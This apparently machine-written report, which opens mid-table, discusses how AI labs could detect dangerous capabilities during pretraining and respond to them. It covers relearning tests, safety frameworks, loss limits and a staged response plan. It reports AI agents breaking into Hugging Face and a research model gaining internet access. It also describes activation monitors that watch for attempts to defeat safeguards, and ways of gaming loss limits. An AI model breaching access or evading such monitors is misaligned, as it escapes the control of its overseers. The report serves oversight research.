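| 10 million (1%) | 12 million (1.2%) | Little sign of retained knowledge, but anyone with the text can quickly teach the subject |
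| 800 million (80%) | 850 million (85%) | The treated model is about as far from the capability as one that never had it |
| 800 million (80%) | 100 million (10%) | The treated model learns unusually slowly and may be damaged |

Without the comparison model, researchers can wrongly conclude that the intervention failed because the capability recovered in 1% of the original tokens, or that it succeeded because recovery took 80%. A model that already knows the language may need much less text to learn a subject than it needed during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, for instance, caught up on medical papers very quickly.

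*BLUR* (2025) found that fine-tuning on text loosely related to a suppressed subject brought back some of the model's knowledge of it, and that closely related text usually brought back more. A developer can test first with loosely related text, which teaches the model less about the subject, and then with text on the subject itself.

Training a full-size comparison model is expensive. The developer could run the whole test on smaller models or use an early checkpoint as the comparison, although an early checkpoint may learn slowly just because it has learned less overall.

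In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 628 facts, then tested them on 157 others that could not be inferred from the first set, such as the years of unrelated events. They used this test instead of counting tokens because relearning time has no reliable baseline. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

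This works for separate facts but not for a skill such as copying, because practice on some examples improves performance on all of them. Even for facts, the results need careful interpretation. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions about some invented authors and found that it improved on questions about other invented authors, though it could not have known about any of these people. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped it guess.

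### Checking for damage

Slow relearning is evidence that the capability is gone only if the model still works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after fine-tuning. Some versions treated with other methods regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

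In their main results, Deeb and Roger counted only models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to keep, a limit they set in advance. A developer could set similar limits for several skills, concentrating on those most likely to suffer, such as biology after an intervention on medicine, or translation after one on induction. Each skill needs its own limit because an average over many tests can hide a serious loss in one.

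## When and how a lab could act on an early alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it and has decided beforehand what to do. By late 2026, the leading AI companies had rules for testing models, had paused or delayed training several times, and had begun to discuss shared limits on pretraining. In the published accounts of these decisions, no developer reports changing a pretraining run because of a signal inside the model. The decisions involved commercial models of undisclosed size, and the only specific capability a company gave as a reason for slowing down was skill at cyberattacks.

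### Rules for models still in training

Several developers have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The frameworks also cover when the developer will test for these capabilities and how the results will affect development and release.

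In the Forum's example of a behavioural test, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, with or without the model's help, and assessors measure how much the model raises the success rate. Repeating this at every checkpoint would be impractical. A partly pretrained model might also do badly even if it had the capability, because it has learned to continue text rather than to answer a novice's questions. The developer would first have to fine-tune a copy.

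OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, that threshold covers a model that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended systems when given only a general goal.

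A model that reaches the Critical threshold has long since acquired the simpler skills involved, so the threshold gives little early warning. But OpenAI acted in August 2026 when it could not rule out a Critical capability from preliminary evaluations of its forthcoming model Astra. It tightened security, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the closest precedent for acting on an uncertain alarm, although the evidence came from the model's performance on tests.

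Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A 100-day pretraining run could outlast several versions, so a developer should decide how it will respond to an alarm before the run starts, when it sets the threshold.

Legal duties are a less certain basis for testing checkpoints. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed internally, to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A model partway through pretraining would normally fall into neither group. This is one company's account of its own process, and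 the Code may require more. OpenAI's clearest commitment to act during development is in its Preparedness Framework, which the company says includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

### An internal signal that can stop training

OpenAI already uses signals from inside a model that can lead to a pause, but it does so during reinforcement learning and evaluations, not pretraining. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation to check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

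If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference computation it covers.

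These classifiers detect bad behavior as it happens, not a capability that is beginning to form. They would also have no output to classify during ordinary pretraining, because the model predicts existing text rather than generating its own. A pretraining monitor therefore has to run each checkpoint on inputs chosen to test for the capability.

The procedure around the classifiers would transfer more easily to pretraining. A fast test screens everything, slower tests examine what it flags, and someone has to clear the flag by a deadline. A pretraining alarm would need a longer deadline, because brief fine-tuning takes hours and reinforcement learning takes days even at 1 billion parameters.

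The run could usually continue in the meantime, because a model in pretraining takes no actions, unlike an agent with access to tools, which can do harm within minutes. The main risk of continuing is that a later rollback would discard the additional computation. If the weights are poorly secured, however, further training also makes them more valuable to a thief.

### Pauses and a delay in 2026

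OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while the company tested its safeguards with smaller-scale training. OpenAI said it paused mainly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early evidence about Astra suggested that stronger models could do more damage. It used the pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

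A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, and it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers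 for the next stage of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders would need to see the company's training schedule to answer that.

These decisions show that companies in close competition will sometimes stop or postpone expensive training. The stated reasons were security incidents, test results and general caution, so the decisions are not evidence that internal detection works. Anthropic postponed a run before it began, which is easier than interrupting one because no completed training is thrown away.

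### Safety cases for training

A developer could include its response to an alarm in a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training as well as release, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes a rigorous argument harder than in aviation or nuclear power.

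Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for gaps and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A new problem that might invalidate the documentation's safety argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

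OpenAI's wording covers reinforcement learning, but most of this procedure would suit pretraining as well. Providing the evidence would be harder, because a lab whose pretraining safety case relied on an early alarm would have to show that the alarm would go off in time and that the planned response would work. Howe's experiments support the first claim for copying in very small transformers, but there is no comparable evidence for any dangerous capability. For now, an honest safety case would have to rest mainly on other safeguards, such as filtering known hazards from the start, securing the weights and testing the model after pretraining.

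IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a second Chinese report, describes an OpenAI guideline that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any data it generated and any grading it did. A developer who rolls back pretraining needs the same record for the discarded checkpoints, because if one of them has already produced training data for another model, the rollback doesn't remove its influence on that model.

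### Limits based on pretraining loss

All the alarms considered so far require somebody to name the capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit that doesn't. He argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, or equivalently their pretraining loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

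Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss is between about 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. A model series would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate but would take about seven weeks at the recent rate, which leaves little time to invent new tests.

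Loss measures a model's general strength but cannot identify which capability it has acquired, and an ability that affects few tokens barely changes the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers can use a loss limit to decide when to be careful, but they still have to find out which capabilities to watch for.

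#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published its own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's models differed more:

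| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3 on the index. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Even without such changes, the figures are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models each have a total loss of 120 nats on the same passage, but one reads it as 130 tokens and the other as 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75.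 Testing both models on the same passage and dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but not the effect of deliberate changes to training.

Kaplan's third concern is that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He proposes combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

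#### What a loss limit would leave unused

The forecasting group AI Futures Project also analysed the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The group considered a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least several months, and concluded that it would help, though less than some other ways of slowing AI progress.

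Larsen and colleagues illustrate how a developer could cheat with a model that never produces the letter Z. If the model assigns zero probability to a token that occurs, its loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. If one test token in 1,000 contained the letter and each added 100 nats of loss, the average loss would rise by 0.1 nats, equivalent to about eight months of OpenAI's recent progress. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to draw out hidden abilities. A developer would use the same kind of elicitation after an internal alarm.

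They worry more about the research that would continue under a cap. Developers would keep finding better training methods without using them, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who obtained the methods, could then advance very quickly. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too. They also think further reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models may be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, a cap on loss alone would not hold progress back for long.

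A lab could combine a loss limit with a capability alarm. A new low in loss could trigger broad tests for capabilities nobody had listed, while the alarm could use precursors to detect the few capabilities whose mechanisms are known.

### How reliable an alarm must be: an illustrative calculation

Acting early saves computation if the developer would otherwise have to repeat the work later. In the 20-trillion-token run used to illustrate rollback, returning from 4.5 to 3.5 trillion tokens discards 1 trillion tokens, or 5% of the run. Returning to the same checkpoint after finishing the run discards 16.5 trillion tokens, or 82.5%.

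Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is right, $s$ the probability that an early intervention works, $c$ the cost of the early rollback and $w$ the cost of the late one. Ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $pw$. Acting on it costs $c$, and if the alarm was right but the intervention fails, the developer still has to pay for the late rollback. Acting early therefore costs less on average when

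$$c+p(1-s)w<pw,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{c}{sw}.$$

The alarm has to be right only 6% of the time if the intervention always works, and 12% of the time if the intervention works half the time. An alarm that is right 18% of the time, as in the example with 50 monitored capabilities, would meet both thresholds.

This calculation, which seems to justify a rollback after almost any alarm, assumes that the developer would otherwise have to roll back later. A company could instead restrict who uses the finished model or refuse certain requests, which would take far less computation. The calculation also leaves out a more precise test, fine-tuning a copy of the model. This takes much less computation than repeating 1 trillion tokens, so it is worth doing first even when an immediate rollback would be worthwhile.

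### Pretraining or a later stage

Acting early saves computation and also disrupts less, because a checkpoint partway through pretraining usually has no customers and few other models depend on it. After release, a developer may have to withdraw a model from many users, and cannot recall weights that others have downloaded or stolen. For some subjects, there is also a technical reason to act early. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge their filtered models never acquired was harder to restore than knowledge suppressed by circuit breaking.

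Much of what makes a model dangerous may come after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and he attributes nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' capability scores to April 2024, roughly when developers began to put more effort into reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove the cause, and pretraining has since sped up again. Still, a developer who looked only at pretraining would have missed a large part of this progress.

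Pretraining can limit which abilities later training brings out. Reinforcement learning failed to draw out abilities when the pretraining data contained almost no relevant examples. This is a reason to act early against hazardous knowledge. It gives less reason to expect early action to work against a tendency such as deceit, which further training can build from ordinary abilities.

Another difficulty, seen in cybersecurity, is that finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills whether the person asking wants to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A developer who suppressed those skills in pretraining would lose the defensive uses too, whereas a later safeguard can depend on who is asking and why. Removable modules could also let a developer restrict a capability to some users, but only if the developer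 separated that subject before the model learned it.

Stopping to act on an alarm could also put a lab behind its competitors. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rollback might take less time. If the illustrative run takes 100 days, repeating 5% of it takes five days, and a week to prepare and test new data brings the total to 12. That is less than a third of Anthropic's delay, but a developer could not accept it for each of the four or five false alarms expected when monitoring 50 capabilities with a 9% false-alarm rate. Shared rules would put a company that stops at less of a disadvantage if its competitors followed them.

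An early alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to test further, and it seldom justifies changing a run by itself. The best targets for intervention are specific bodies of knowledge, when the lab can identify the relevant text and the model has not yet trained on most of it. Safeguards applied after pretraining are better suited to general skills with many good uses and to abilities that develop during reinforcement learning.

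### Matching the response to the evidence

A developer can divide its response into stages, so that an alarm alone triggers only actions that are easy to reverse. Each later stage should require a different kind of evidence, because repeating a flawed measurement repeats its errors. More senior people should approve more expensive steps, and people outside the training team should take part in any decision to discard or accept a large stretch of work.

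OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already names suitable people for the later stages: a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that legislation should provide for evaluators embedded in AI companies, and says that Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could confirm that a developer followed a plan it had written before the run.

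The plan below assumes an alarm calibrated for the unwanted capability. So far, such alarms exist only for harmless abilities in small models, so at most companies the first two rows would be research for now, while the last three could already apply.

| Strength of signal | Next test | Proportionate action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internal score passes its fixed threshold once | Measure it again at the next checkpoint, alongside a second signal of a different kind | Continue training; save complete checkpoints more often | The monitoring team |
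| The internal score stays high and a continuous behavioural score begins to rise | Fine-tune an isolated copy briefly, with a much earlier checkpoint for comparison | Continue training; hold back later text on the subject; try replacement data on a smaller model | The heads of the training run and of safety |
| The fine-tuned copy does far better than the comparison checkpoint | Have a separate team repeat the test with stronger elicitation | Pause the run and restrict access to its checkpoints; then choose between filtering, rollback and later safeguards | Senior reviewers, each with a veto, after reading a dissenting report |
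| The model passes a fixed test for a dangerous capability, or tests cannot rule the capability out | Test the full range of harmful uses; trace any data or grading the model has produced | Stop work that lacks adequate security; resume only with safeguards that fit the capability | Company leaders, with board oversight and outside evaluators |
| Loss reaches an agreed limit and no specific capability has raised an alarm | Run broad capability tests, including tests after reinforcement learning | Train no further past the limit until monitoring reaches the agreed milestone | The companies that agreed the limit, with an independent adjudicator |
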